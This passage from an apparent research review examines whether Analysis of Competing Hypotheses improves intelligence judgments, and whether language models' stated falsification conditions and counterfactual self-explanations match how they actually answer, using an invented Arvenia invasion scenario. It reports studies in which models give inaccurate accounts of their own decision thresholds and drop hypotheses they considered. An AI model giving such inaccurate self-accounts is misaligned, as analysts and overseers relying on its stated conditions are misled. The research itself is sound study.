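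That description comes from *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), which reports the first direct test of whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. Later papers usually cite the 2008 journal version, whose first author is Paul Lehner. The team recruited 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, and randomly assigned 12 to use ACH. All 24 investigated the explosion that wrecked a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. The three suggested causes were that a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, that friction had caused a spark, and that the gun captain had planted a device.

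The participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the causes after each round. The researchers had arranged the evidence so that the first two rounds favoured the ramming and the planted device, but by the end friction had the least evidence against it. If ACH worked as intended, its users should have come to favour friction. They raised friction only from 23 points to 32, and ramming still led with 36. The group without ACH ended with friction at 29 and ramming at 43. The difference between the two groups' shifts was too small to rule out chance.

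The team also measured how closely people's confidence in a cause predicted how favourably they would rate the next batch of evidence for it. A correlation of 0 would mean no such bias. It was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, and the difference was again not reliable. Among people with no experience of analysis, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among former analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without. So ACH may help beginners, but these subgroups contained only five or seven people each.

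The most informative experiment involved 50 British intelligence analysts on a training course, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. Half received a half-day of training in ACH and used it on the task, while the other half worked as they liked and had the training afterwards. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the analysts' written work. Each analyst also gave probabilities on a separate page.

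The task was to decide which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45% of the population of an imaginary region. The analysts received 12 facts about the man, such as his age, his languages and whether he had a job, along with the percentage of each tribe that each fact applied to. He had taken a truth serum, so they could rely on his answers. If the facts are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives the four tribes probabilities of 8, 15, 46 and 31%.

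Only 9 of the 25 analysts who used ACH chose the correct tribe as the most likely, as did 8 of the 24 who did not use it. The ACH users' probabilities differed from the correct ones by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 points for the control group and 33 for random numbers. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, later described the ACH group as "marginally less accurate". That slightly overstates the evidence, since a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in seven if ACH made no difference. The probabilities were also incoherent. Each analyst's four figures should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without.

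Dhami and colleagues found that few analysts followed the instructions. Only 5 of the 25 ACH users relied on inconsistent evidence alone, and 19 combined evidence for and against each tribe, which was more sensible. But only 3 ACH users used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 in the control group. ACH has no step for prior probabilities, and people who are busy filling in a matrix may forget them.

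Two arithmetical corrections helped far more than ACH did. The researchers first adjusted each analyst's figures by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100%. If an analyst had given 20, 30, 40 and 30%, for example, they subtracted five points from each. This reduced the average error for all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. The researchers then averaged the corrected figures of the whole group, which reduced the error to 9 points, a total reduction of 61%. Averaging the figures of only two or three analysts gave most of the benefit.

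These gains look less impressive when compared with simple alternatives. Someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have been off by 13.5 points, which is better than the typical analyst after correction. Someone who gave each tribe its share of the population would have been off by 9.5 points, about as good as the average of all 50 analysts. The ranking of the tribes improved as the groups grew, which didn't happen with random numbers, so averaging did extract some real information. Still, most of the 61% came from removing errors the analysts could have avoided.

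ACH did have one clear benefit in this experiment. The analysts rated how useful each of the 12 facts was, and the researchers compared these ratings with how much each fact actually improved the chances of identifying the tribe. The correlation was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without. This is the most important result for falsification conditions, because writing one requires knowing which observations separate the hypotheses. Working along the rows of a matrix seems to teach people this. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the analysts were rating facts that someone had already listed for them, with the percentages attached. The knowledge also didn't improve their conclusions. In the control group, analysts who rated the facts well also gave better probabilities, but among ACH users there was almost no such connection. They may have identified the useful evidence and then applied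 a scoring rule that discarded much of it.

Karvetski and Mandel tried to make the task more realistic. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and gave them six cases. In each case, a suspect in a graffiti investigation was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check, with a verdict such as "likely", and the claims of two informants with official reliability grades. Before seeing any case, the participants gave the probability they attached to each of these words and grades. The researchers could then apply Bayes' rule to each person's own numbers and compare the result with that person's judgment.

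ACH users came no closer to the Bayesian answer than the control group, and both groups' estimates were much too close to 50%. The researchers also built the cases in mirrored pairs, in which the same evidence pointed in opposite directions. People's answers to the two cases in a pair differed by 22 points on average with ACH and 18 without. This slight loss of consistency was borderline statistically significant, but it is awkward for defenders of ACH, who often say that structure makes analysts more consistent.

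Another result makes the British analysts' findings less encouraging. When an informant's claim was no more informative than a coin toss, ACH users should have rated it the same under both hypotheses. Instead they favoured the hypothesis the informant had named, and gave the claim about a third of the weight of a perfectly reliable one. They apparently responded to what the report said and neglected how strong it was as evidence.

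Karvetski and Mandel also summarise two other studies. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrived. In a 2020 experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, participants acting as analysts gave less coherent probabilities after using ACH than before. They also tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as separate pieces of evidence. An analyst might do the same by counting field hospitals and the trucks that carry their tents separately. The mistake became more common when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

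The newest experiments examine the ACH matrix and the confirmation bias it is meant to remove. Dhami, Belton and colleagues, in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 161 people at a British university the same evidence in one of three layouts. People who saw the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns were less likely to rely only on confirming evidence. Heuer's layout, with hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows, did not have this effect. In a second study, 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets worked on four similar problems without ACH training. About two thirds weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied only on confirming evidence, and 15% relied only on disconfirming evidence, as ACH prescribes. If most analysts don't have the bias, a technique for removing it can't achieve much. Nearly everyone who weighed both sides changed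 their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only a third of those who relied on disconfirming evidence alone did so, but that group had just nine people.

A 2024 review of seven articles describing six experiments concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgments and may even make them worse, though parts of the technique might help. The review discouraged agencies from making ACH or training in it compulsory. One of the review's two authors helped run several of the experiments, so it is not an independent check on them, but none of the individual results contradict its conclusion.

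### The case for ACH

Stephen Coulthart reached the opposite conclusion in his 2017 review of twelve structured techniques. He judged ACH effective and called its evidence base "highly credible". At that point the evidence consisted of Folker's comparison, the USS Iowa study and a few others with fewer than 30 participants each, some of which had no suitable control group. His verdict was too generous even for 2017, and it is now out of date because the larger experiments came afterwards.

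Defenders of ACH argue more persuasively that the tests were artificial. The British analysts received a complete list of hypotheses, exact percentages and a witness who couldn't lie. Dhami and colleagues reply that if ACH doesn't help with a tidy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a messy one. This is convincing for the scoring rule, since a method of adding up evidence that fails when the evidence is exact is unlikely to do better when it is vague. The reply is less convincing for the rest of ACH. Heuer also wanted analysts to think of hypotheses they would have missed, notice what was absent and suspect deception, and the tidy task gave them no chance to do so. In the Indian case, he blames a failure to consider that India might be hiding its preparations, and an experiment that supplies all the hypotheses can't show whether ACH would have prevented that failure.

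Heuer also valued the matrix as an audit trail because it would let a reader see how the analyst had reached a judgment and identify any step they disagreed with. This benefit doesn't depend on accuracy, so most of the experiments don't test it, but it requires analysts to base their conclusions on the matrix. Dhami and colleagues found that 9 of the 25 ACH users gave a final answer that didn't match their own matrix, so an auditor relying on those matrices would have been misled. In the control group, all 16 analysts whose reasoning they could check gave an answer consistent with that reasoning.

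### The untested last step

None of the experiments described here tested whether milestones or indicators are useful, or whether people who write them down revise their judgments better. Participants in the USS Iowa study received the evidence in rounds, which would have suited such a test, but nobody asked them to say beforehand what would change their minds. Karvetski and Mandel used a version of ACH that ended with the probabilities and had no step for indicators.

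A study by Maegherman and colleagues (2020) came a little closer to testing whether people can write falsification conditions, because it let 191 Dutch law students choose which further questions to ask about a suspect. Students with ACH training mostly chose questions that might clear him, as did students who had only read about cognitive bias. Choosing a question is part of writing a falsification condition, but the students did not have to say in advance what they would conclude from each answer.

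Only the British analysts had to complete step 8. Dhami and colleagues report that 18 of the 25 ACH users listed at least one indicator. The other seven listed none, even though they had just been trained and had instructions in front of them. Of the 68 indicators listed, 22 would have supported the analyst's conclusion and 19 would have counted against it. The other 27 could have done either, depending on circumstances, so the analyst had not committed to a direction. The control group wasn't asked for indicators, so the effect of ACH on them is unknown. The researchers did not check whether the 68 indicators would have distinguished between the tribes, and the analysts received no new evidence that could have shown whether they would act on their indicators.

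The question was also poorly suited to testing milestones. A man's tribe doesn't change, so there were no developments to track, as there are with an army on a border. The experiments therefore count against ACH's scoring but leave open whether stated conditions are useful. A procedure for a language model could drop the sum of negative ratings without losing anything the tests support. There is a better case for keeping the row-by-row comparison of each observation under every hypothesis, because that is the part that helped the British analysts recognise useful evidence.

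## What models write when told to use these techniques

The easiest way to get falsification conditions from a language model is to ask for them. An analyst can paste a description of a technique into the prompt with almost no effort, so training a model for this purpose makes sense only if it produces better conditions than prompting does.

### Early attempts

In *What ChatGPT Can and Can't Do for Intelligence*, Coulthart, Keller and Young (2023) gave Heuer's eight steps for ACH to GPT-4, a model now several generations old, and asked it whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. (Coulthart also wrote the 2017 review that judged ACH effective.) They had to tell GPT-4 about the full-scale invasion because its training data ended in 2021. GPT-4 produced three hypotheses: Russia would use nuclear weapons, fight only a conventional war, or use the weapons only as a bargaining tool.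 It then filled in a matrix, judged the third most likely, and listed milestones to watch for.

A 2023 model could already produce something for step 8, which seven of the 25 British analysts had left blank. Coulthart and his co-authors compared the output to a first draft by an entry-level analyst, which seems about right. A government that makes nuclear threats while fighting with conventional weapons fits both the second and third hypotheses, so hardly any milestone could separate them. The three authors did not grade the milestones.

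They also asked GPT-4 to check the Iran section of a published American threat assessment against ICD 203. GPT-4 called the passage on cyber operations vague, a criticism that would apply to most unclassified assessments. Its suggestion to give a clearer timeline for a possible Iranian bomb is more useful.

A year later McMahon (2024), a US government analyst on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, proposed a more systematic experiment in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* but reported no results. McMahon wrote criteria for judging an AI tool against standards 3 and 4 of the directive. The tool must cite its sources so that an analyst can check them, and it must separate facts from characterisations. If a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy ran red lights and drove the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool should include those details, not just the characterisation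 that he drove "evasively". If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, the tool should change its findings.

That last criterion comes close to a test of revision. But McMahon left out the indicator clauses of both standards to keep the criteria simple and testable. This is understandable, since it is harder to find out whether an indicator would actually change the judgment than to see whether a citation is there. As a result, the proposed experiment would have skipped the part of the directive that matters most here.

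### Twelve techniques and fifteen models

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether prompted techniques help. Its 988 cases come from documents that experts had already finished, such as research papers, company filings with analysts' commentary, engineers' accounts of computer outages, and US government reports on transport and chemical accidents. None concerns war or intelligence. A language model removed the conclusions from each case and kept the facts, and a second AI agent checked that the answer hadn't leaked. An accident case, for example, keeps the timeline, instrument readings and maintenance history but omits the probable cause. The model being tested then has to propose hypotheses worth investigating and support each one.

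Fifteen models answered every case directly and also with a choice of twelve techniques adapted from a handbook by Pherson and Heuer. They could run several techniques in sequence. The techniques include ACH, an assumptions check, devil's advocacy, and a procedure that starts with the facts that best distinguish between the explanations.

To grade the results, another model compared two sets of hypotheses for the same case and picked the better one, then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. It judged how well the facts supported each hypothesis, how insightful the hypothesis was and, where a model could submit several, how broad a range the set covered. The researchers converted these verdicts into ratings similar to those used in chess. Without the techniques, the best and worst models were more than 360 points apart.

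With the techniques, nine models gained and six lost, and the mean change was almost exactly zero. Across all fifteen, a model's original strength was only weakly correlated with its gain (−0.10), although Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained 88 points and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost 58.

Zhong and colleagues emphasise these differences between models. Their ratings also differ by field, in a way that matters more for conflict assessments:

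| Field | Hypotheses per case | Models that gained (of 15) | Mean change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | one | 2 | −34 |
| Machine learning | one | 5 | −17 |
| Social science | one | 4 | −25 |
| Financial analysis | several | 11 | +24 |
| Computer outages | several | 10 | +13 |
| Accident investigation | several | 12 | +38 |

The techniques mostly hurt where a model could submit only one hypothesis and mostly helped where it could submit several, which makes some sense because most of them are meant to generate and compare alternatives. Kimi K2.5 inflates the gains. Without it, the average gain falls to 11 points for financial analysis and 27 for accident investigation. These results are mildly encouraging for conflict assessment, which looks more like accident investigation than like a biology paper because it involves several explanations for a complicated set of facts. But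 accident investigators study events that have already happened, while the Arvenian government may not have decided yet what to do.

A more serious limit is that nobody compared the hypotheses with the truth. A set that left out the real cause of a crash could still win its comparison if it was well argued. The judge's ranking of the models agreed closely with that of human experts, who made 1,500 comparisons in three of the fields, though the agreement was much weaker in biomedicine. This shows that the judge's preferences are similar to the experts', but experts can prefer a hypothesis that is wrong.

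The experiment also provides little evidence about falsification conditions. The models gave no probabilities, and none of the twelve techniques is an indicator list. In accident cases, a model had to support its hypotheses with facts already in the file. In research cases, it wrote a plan for testing its hypothesis, which is closer to a falsification condition, but it didn't have to specify which result would lead it to reject the hypothesis.

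Zhong and colleagues did find one fault that would directly damage an indicator list. In several of the logs they read, a model had worked out a rich set of possibilities and then submitted only a few of them. They call this "candidate compression" and present it as a possible explanation for some of the losses. Suppose a model considers an invasion, a bluff and a limited raid on one Belmark town, and drops the raid from its final answer. It will then list no indicators for a raid. A reader could question a likelihood ratio that looks too high, but would have no way of noticing that the raid is missing. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) raises the similar concern that commanders who use AI may never see some of their options, which is a different problem from giving the wrong weight to options they can see.

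### Arguments that an analyst can take apart

A tool that shows its intermediate work would make such gaps easier to find. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one for people who reason from collections of documents. The tool breaks each argument into roles that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin distinguished. In the Arvenian case, the claim might be that an invasion is unlikely, and the grounds might be that Arvenia has announced an exercise. The warrant is the rule that connects them, here that armies usually go home after an exercise they have announced. A rebuttal is a condition under which the claim fails, such as the exercise being a cover story. Other roles are support for the warrant and limits on the claim.

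When an analyst enters two rival claims, GroundWork retrieves evidence from the documents and arranges it in a matrix modelled on ACH, with the items that best distinguish between the claims at the top. The language model can propose additions, but the analyst must accept them before they enter the argument. The analyst can also overrule the model's classification of which claim an item supports, or set an item aside to see the argument without it. The program marks any summary based on the old version as out of date.

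Vink and colleagues illustrate this with an invented analyst who asks whether the United States can end its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. The analyst uses five public reports to compare two answers, "can" and "cannot". Most of the evidence fits both. Dependence on China, for instance, shows a problem but not whether anyone will solve it in time. The analyst therefore records the growth of processing and magnet manufacturing as indicators to watch. The example shows well how a matrix can lead to indicators, a connection that Heuer left implicit. But the researchers invented the scenario to demonstrate the tool, and it gives no figure for how fast the growth would have to be.

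A second scenario shows why counting items is risky. A researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients, and the tool finds sixteen items for the claim and four against. Twelve of the sixteen come from mouse studies, and the drug did not help patients in the one large trial on them. The argument depends on the warrant that what works in mice will work in people, which none of the papers states.

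The evaluation involved only four professionals, from consulting, business, law and immunology, who each spent about an hour on a video call while the researchers guided them through GroundWork. None worked in intelligence. The participants recognised the structure from their own work and liked being able to challenge one piece of an argument at a time. The lawyer pointed out that the structure doesn't show how much weight a source should get, since one Supreme Court ruling outweighs many lower-court rulings. The researchers did not compare the tool with an ordinary chatbot or measure whether anyone reached better conclusions, and they warn that an explicit argument can still be wrong. They also note that the tool works on a fixed set of documents and has limited support for claims that hold only if some other condition is met. Both limits would be serious in a crisis, when reports arrive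 daily and the analyst wants to record conditional claims.

### What the agencies do now

American agencies were cautious at first. In 2024 some managers banned or severely limited their analysts' use of generative AI, according to SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024). The CIA had a chatbot, OSIRIS, that summarised public sources, but it did not produce analytic products (Aspen Institute, 2024).

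That line has since moved. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that he also said AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments and compare their drafts with tradecraft standards. He added that the AI won't do the analysts' thinking for them, but it's hard to see how that can be entirely true, since a key judgment is the conclusion of that thinking. In June CIA director John Ratcliffe promised to take "smart risks" with AI but said that "only people can decide which is the right way to go", according to Insurance Journal (2026).

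The CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, published several essays on the subject in 2026. Martin's *AI and Expertise* describes intelligence as a delegation. Policymakers can't watch a foreign government deliberate, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them. An analyst who lets a model draft the judgment delegates a second time, and may then know little more than the policymaker does about where a 25% estimate came from. Edmondson's *Judgment Under Tempo* argues that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility gradually make it harder for analysts to sustain deeper understanding and restraint, and that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error. A tidy list of indicators is very legible, so such a platform could easily reward it. Schlickenmaier, in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, fears the opposite failure, that agencies will become obsolete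 unless they radically change their processes.

McMahon suggested adding a sentence to ICD 203 requiring analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgment and be able to explain it. This would keep a person responsible but wouldn't give them any new way to check the model.

### Watching the indicators after the report

A person or a program could watch for the events listed in a model's falsification conditions. When one occurred, the model would write a new assessment, and a log would record the change next to the one the first assessment had specified. If the model wrote the new assessment in a fresh context, it couldn't copy the specified figure. The nearest published proposal is The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, which argues that the alternatives and contingencies an analyst considers aren't kept with the finished report, and suggests that AI could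 preserve them in a searchable log.

For the second Arvenian assessment, such a log might look like this:

| Date | Event | Effect stated in advance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Field hospitals with blood arrive | above 50% | 25% | 55% |
| 18 March | Arvenia calls up railway reservists | higher | 55% | 55% |
| 27 March | Still no trains to take units home | none | 55% | 65% |

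The first entry matches what was promised. A supervisor should ask why the estimate didn't move in the second. There might be a good reason, for example that the hospitals and the reservists are partly the same evidence, but someone has to state it. ICD 203 doesn't require this link between old indicators and new judgments.

As the third entry shows, a program that responds only to sightings will miss trains that fail to arrive, so each indicator needs a date by which its absence counts. The original assessment listed the trains' arrival as a reason to lower the estimate but omitted their absence as a reason to raise it. The system would also need regular reassessments whether or not anything on the list had happened, because a coup in Arvenia's capital isn't on the list but would matter a great deal.

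Long lists of indicators make false alarms likely. Suppose a model lists twenty indicators, each with a 30% chance of appearing within the month if an invasion is coming and a 5% chance if Arvenia is bluffing. Each indicator is fairly strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 6. But if they are independent, at least one will appear in 64% of bluffs, and at least one is almost certain to appear before an invasion. The fact that at least one has appeared therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, which should raise a 20% estimate of invasion to 28%.

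If the month ends and exactly one of the twenty indicators has appeared, the analyst should lower her estimate of an invasion, because an invasion would probably have set off about six. A program that reports each sighting and ignores the nineteen indicators that didn't appear would wrongly raise her estimate. If the indicators were independent, waiting until four had appeared would work far better, since that would happen before 89% of invasions and in under 2% of bluffs. But real indicators aren't independent, and one large exercise can set off half the list at once. A short list of indicators that measure different things is probably safer than even a well-chosen threshold.

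### Conditions as decoration

A model can also technically satisfy ICD 203 with a condition as vague as "a significant change in Arvenian force posture". An AI assistant that compares drafts with the standards, as the CIA plans, might well approve it. *Before the Action* provides some evidence for this worry. When the judge scored each set of hypotheses on its own, from 1 to 5, instead of comparing two sets, nearly every model averaged above 4. The best and worst models were less than one point apart, although they were hundreds of rating points apart in the comparisons. A checklist applied to one draft at a time would probably approve most boilerplate.

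Requiring the model to give a date for each indicator and its probability under each hypothesis would make it harder to use vague indicators such as "a significant change in force posture", and would give readers numbers they can dispute. The model can still make the numbers up, so someone has to test whether its estimate changes as they imply.

*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an essay in the June issue of the CIA's journal, warns that AI assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. This is an opinion, but a plausible one. McMahon cites experiments from 2022 and 2023 in which AI tools improved some people's work, while others did worse because they used the tools for unsuitable tasks or let the tools' output replace their own judgment. One of the professionals who tried GroundWork said their habit was to "trust but verify", with spot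 checks mainly on familiar subjects, but a policymaker reading about Arvenian logistics is probably unfamiliar with the subject.

Conditions give a sceptical reader something to check, but they may also reassure a busy reader who never checks them. An experiment could separate these effects by giving three groups of readers the same 25% forecast with no conditions, with good conditions such as the arrival of field hospitals, or with worthless conditions such as more massed troops. Half of each group would get a forecast that later proves badly wrong. If worthless conditions raise trust as much as good ones do, the list isn't helping readers judge the forecast. If good conditions work, readers who have them should abandon the bad forecast sooner once the hospitals arrive.

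## Whether the evidence a model names would change its answer

Suppose a language model reads the file on Arvenia, puts the chance of an invasion at 25%, and adds that the arrival of field hospitals would raise its estimate above 50%. It has made one claim about the world, that field hospitals help distinguish an invasion from a bluff, and another about itself, that it would answer above 50% if it read that the hospitals had arrived. Either claim can be true without the other. A model can name the right evidence and then fail to change its estimate when given that evidence. Another model might list a rumour that the Arvenian president is ill, and then raise its estimate on reading it. It would have predicted its own answer correctly, even though the rumour is poor evidence of an invasion.

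When human analysts say what evidence would change their assessment, they are partly promising to change it if that evidence appears, but a model can only predict what it would do in a new session. These predictions are easy to test because nobody has to wait for the evidence to appear in the real world.

### The fresh-context test

A self-generated counterfactual explanation is a model's own statement of how its input would have to differ for its answer to change. Researchers test these explanations in four steps, which would look like this in the Arvenian case:

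1. Give the model the file and record its answer, for example that an invasion is unlikely.
2. In the same conversation, ask which change to the file would make it answer "likely".
3. Make that change and put the new file into a fresh context, a new session in which the model can't see its first answer or the request for a change.
4. Record the new answer. If it is "likely", the explanation is valid.

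Asking for the new answer in the same conversation is easier than starting a new session. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested both methods with seven models and six datasets, and found that staying in the same conversation can badly distort the result. In one example, a model correctly works out that a parcel weighs 16 pounds. Asked to rewrite the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changes one number, which makes the right answer 22. When given the rewritten problem in a new session, it answers 26.

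On school maths problems like this one, a model from the French company Mistral never reached its own target in a fresh context. With the earlier conversation in view, it reached the target 86% of the time, presumably because it could copy the target from there. Keeping the conversation in view can also distort the result in the other direction. When a DeepSeek model rewrote film reviews to reverse its own verdict, 92% of the rewrites reversed it in a fresh context, but only 54% did with the conversation in view.

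An analyst learns very little by reporting the field hospitals in the same chat as the model's forecast. The model may write 55% because the hospitals changed its estimate, or because the chat already contains its prediction that they would.

### Large changes and small ones

A valid change is almost uninformative if it is so large that any model would respond to it. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, therefore also measured whether a change was minimal, meaning the smallest that would reverse the answer. They tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, on three yes-or-no tasks. The models used a person's age and education to judge whether they earned more than $50,000, a house's floor area and numbers of rooms and floors to judge whether it cost more than $1.5 million, and a patient's age, sex, blood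 pressure and cholesterol to judge whether they had heart disease. The answers didn't need to be right, because the test compares each model only with itself.

The tasks are simple enough that each has fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so the researchers could collect a model's answer to every one and see everywhere the answer flips. They could then check whether a proposed change was enough to flip the answer, and how far it went beyond what was needed.

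Each model faced two versions of the request. One asked for any change that would reverse the answer. The other asked for the smallest such change, told the model that it should land just across its own decision boundary, and explained how to measure distance. These are the averages for the seven models:

| Task | Valid, any change | Overshoot | Valid, smallest change | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
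| Income | 97% | 13% | 36% | 2% |
| House prices | 96% | 36% | 20% | 3% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 36% | 27% | 2% |

Overshoot is how much further a valid change went than it needed to, as a share of the distance between the two most different cases in the dataset. When asked for any change that would reverse their answers, the models almost always found one, but it was often much larger than necessary. To raise a house's value above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house the dataset allowed in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. When asked for the smallest change, the models found it only about 15% of the time, and most of their proposals were too small to reverse the answer. The low overshoot in the last column makes the models look better than they were, because small changes succeed mainly when the case was already close to the point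 where the answer changes.

Mayne and colleagues tested other explanations for the failures. They checked whether the models were bad at measuring distance, and o3 picked the nearest of four cases correctly in all 1,000 trials. They also checked whether the line between a model's answers was unstable, so that a change that failed once might succeed on another try. They reworded the income question 50 times for one model, and 91% of its failed changes failed under every wording.

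Models don't seem to try to predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of a DeepSeek model's written reasoning about house prices and found that it covered what generally makes houses expensive, but never how the model itself would answer. They then gave the model a six-step procedure that told it to imagine seeing each changed case in a new session. It followed the steps, but its validity rose only from 21% to 23%. In one attempt, it concluded that reducing a 10,000-square-foot house to 9,500 square feet would probably bring the price below the threshold. Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own answers in another session. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, have since trained models on a related task with some success.

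### Full mobilisation and one field hospital

A model asked what would make an invasion likely could answer that Arvenia would have to order full mobilisation, close its embassy in Belmark and move its whole air force to forward bases. This answer is the counterpart of o3's mansion. The condition would almost certainly prove valid, but it would be useless because Belmark's government would already know by then that war was close.

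If the analyst asks for the least evidence that would change the assessment, the model might name a single field hospital. In a fresh context with a report of that hospital added, it might then answer 30%, which is still "unlikely". This failure is more dangerous because Belmark's planners now believe that a field hospital would be enough to change the assessment. When the hospital arrives and the new assessment stays below 50%, they may conclude that the hospital was harmless, although it was never enough to change the model's answer.

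The analogy is inexact because Mayne and colleagues measured distance between cases, while a warning analyst cares about time and wants the weakest sufficient evidence, which usually comes earlier. There is also no obvious way to tell whether a field hospital is a larger change than a call-up of reservists. An experimenter could avoid the comparison problem by varying the amount of one kind of evidence, with reports of one, three, five and ten field hospitals. If the model says that three would raise its forecast above 50%, but in fresh contexts only ten do, the experimenter has measured the gap between its stated and actual thresholds. Nobody appears to have tried this on a conflict forecast.

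### Model size and more guidance

The models in these tests are old by now, and *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) gives some grounds for hoping that the problem has gone away. In the study, ten models from two families, with between one billion and just over 70 billion weights, judged whether film reviews were positive and how pairs of sentences related to each other. They then made small edits to the text, meant to reverse their own verdicts. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The larger models' edits stayed, if anything, slightly closer to the original, so they didn't succeed by rewriting more of the text.

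Dehghanighobadi and colleagues obtained results that mostly agree with those of Kalyvas and colleagues, but described them as showing the opposite pattern. In their main experiment, the larger model in a family had higher validity in 12 of 18 comparisons and lower validity in five.

Mayne and colleagues, however, found no clear link with general ability. The most likely reason is that their models were all fairly large. A gain of 12 points per doubling can't continue past 100%, and much of it may come from the difference between very small models, which can hardly do the task, and larger ones. Kalyvas and colleagues also didn't have the model's answer to every possible review, so they could measure how close an edit was to the original but not whether a smaller edit would have worked. Their results show that size helps a model reverse its answer with a modest edit, but not that large models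 can identify their thresholds. The newest model in any of these validity tests is o3, from April 2025.

Their comparison of prompts is more worrying for anyone who plans to give a model a tradecraft manual. One prompt made the model first identify the words behind its verdict and then edit only those. Its edits became smaller and fell more often on passages that human readers had marked as important, but they reversed the verdict less often. The extra guidance made the explanations look more like an expert's but describe the model less accurately. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tried a similar prompt with mixed results. For one large model, the share of edits that reversed the verdict fell from 90% to 47% on questions such as whether to grant someone a loan. By analogy, a model that works through Heuer's matrix might list indicators that are better evidence about the conflict, and that any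 warning analyst would approve, but that have less to do with its own forecast.

### Do explanations help someone else predict the model?

Five months after the paper on decision boundaries, its first author and a new set of colleagues published a much more favourable result. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on seven datasets about health, business and ethics. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would answer a similar case that differed in one or two features, such as a patient's age. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it.

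The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by between 4 and 11 percentage points. The researchers express this gain as a share of the largest gain possible. For example, a predictor that is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them has made a third of the possible gain. On this measure, the models scored between 11% and 37%.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and explained that it would avoid taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

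The two papers measure different things, which is why they seem to contradict each other. In the 2025 test, the model picks the change and has to find one close to its own threshold. In the 2026 test, the changes come from real data, many of them leave the answer the same, and an explanation scores well if it roughly conveys which factors affect the model's answers. A model's statement that it gives logistics more weight than troop numbers may therefore be a good guide to its next assessment, even if its statement that three field hospitals would raise its estimate above 50% is false.

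The papers also have no models in common. The newer models may also be better at naming thresholds, and running the 2025 test on them would show whether they are. The percentages are not directly comparable either. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and model judges, but how much they helped depended on how the questions had been altered.

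Another result from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* suggests why explanations help predict a model's answers. The researchers replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer, and the substitutes were about nine tenths as useful as the originals. So most of an explanation's value comes from identifying what a sensible reader would consider important in such a case, because the same things usually matter to the model's answer. The last tenth may be self-knowledge, as Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage in *Would this change your answer?*, where they trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their behaviour. A model did no better at predicting its own behaviour than another model that had learned from the same data.

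A model's list of evidence that would change its conflict assessment is therefore mostly a set of claims about war, with perhaps a little information about the model. The list will mislead readers most when the model's judgment departs from common sense, which is also when they would most want to know what would change its answer.

### From short tasks to long assessments

A conflict file has no fixed grid of possible cases, so nobody can map a model's answers to all of them. Validity can still be measured, but true minimality can't, except along a ladder that someone has built. Richer inputs may also make the task harder. Both 2025 studies included an income task, and three models were tested in both. With two facts about each person, all three models had a validity of at least 89% when the change didn't have to be minimal. With fuller descriptions, one stayed at 100%, one fell to 67% and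 one to 34%. The prompts also differed, so the fuller descriptions may not be the only cause.

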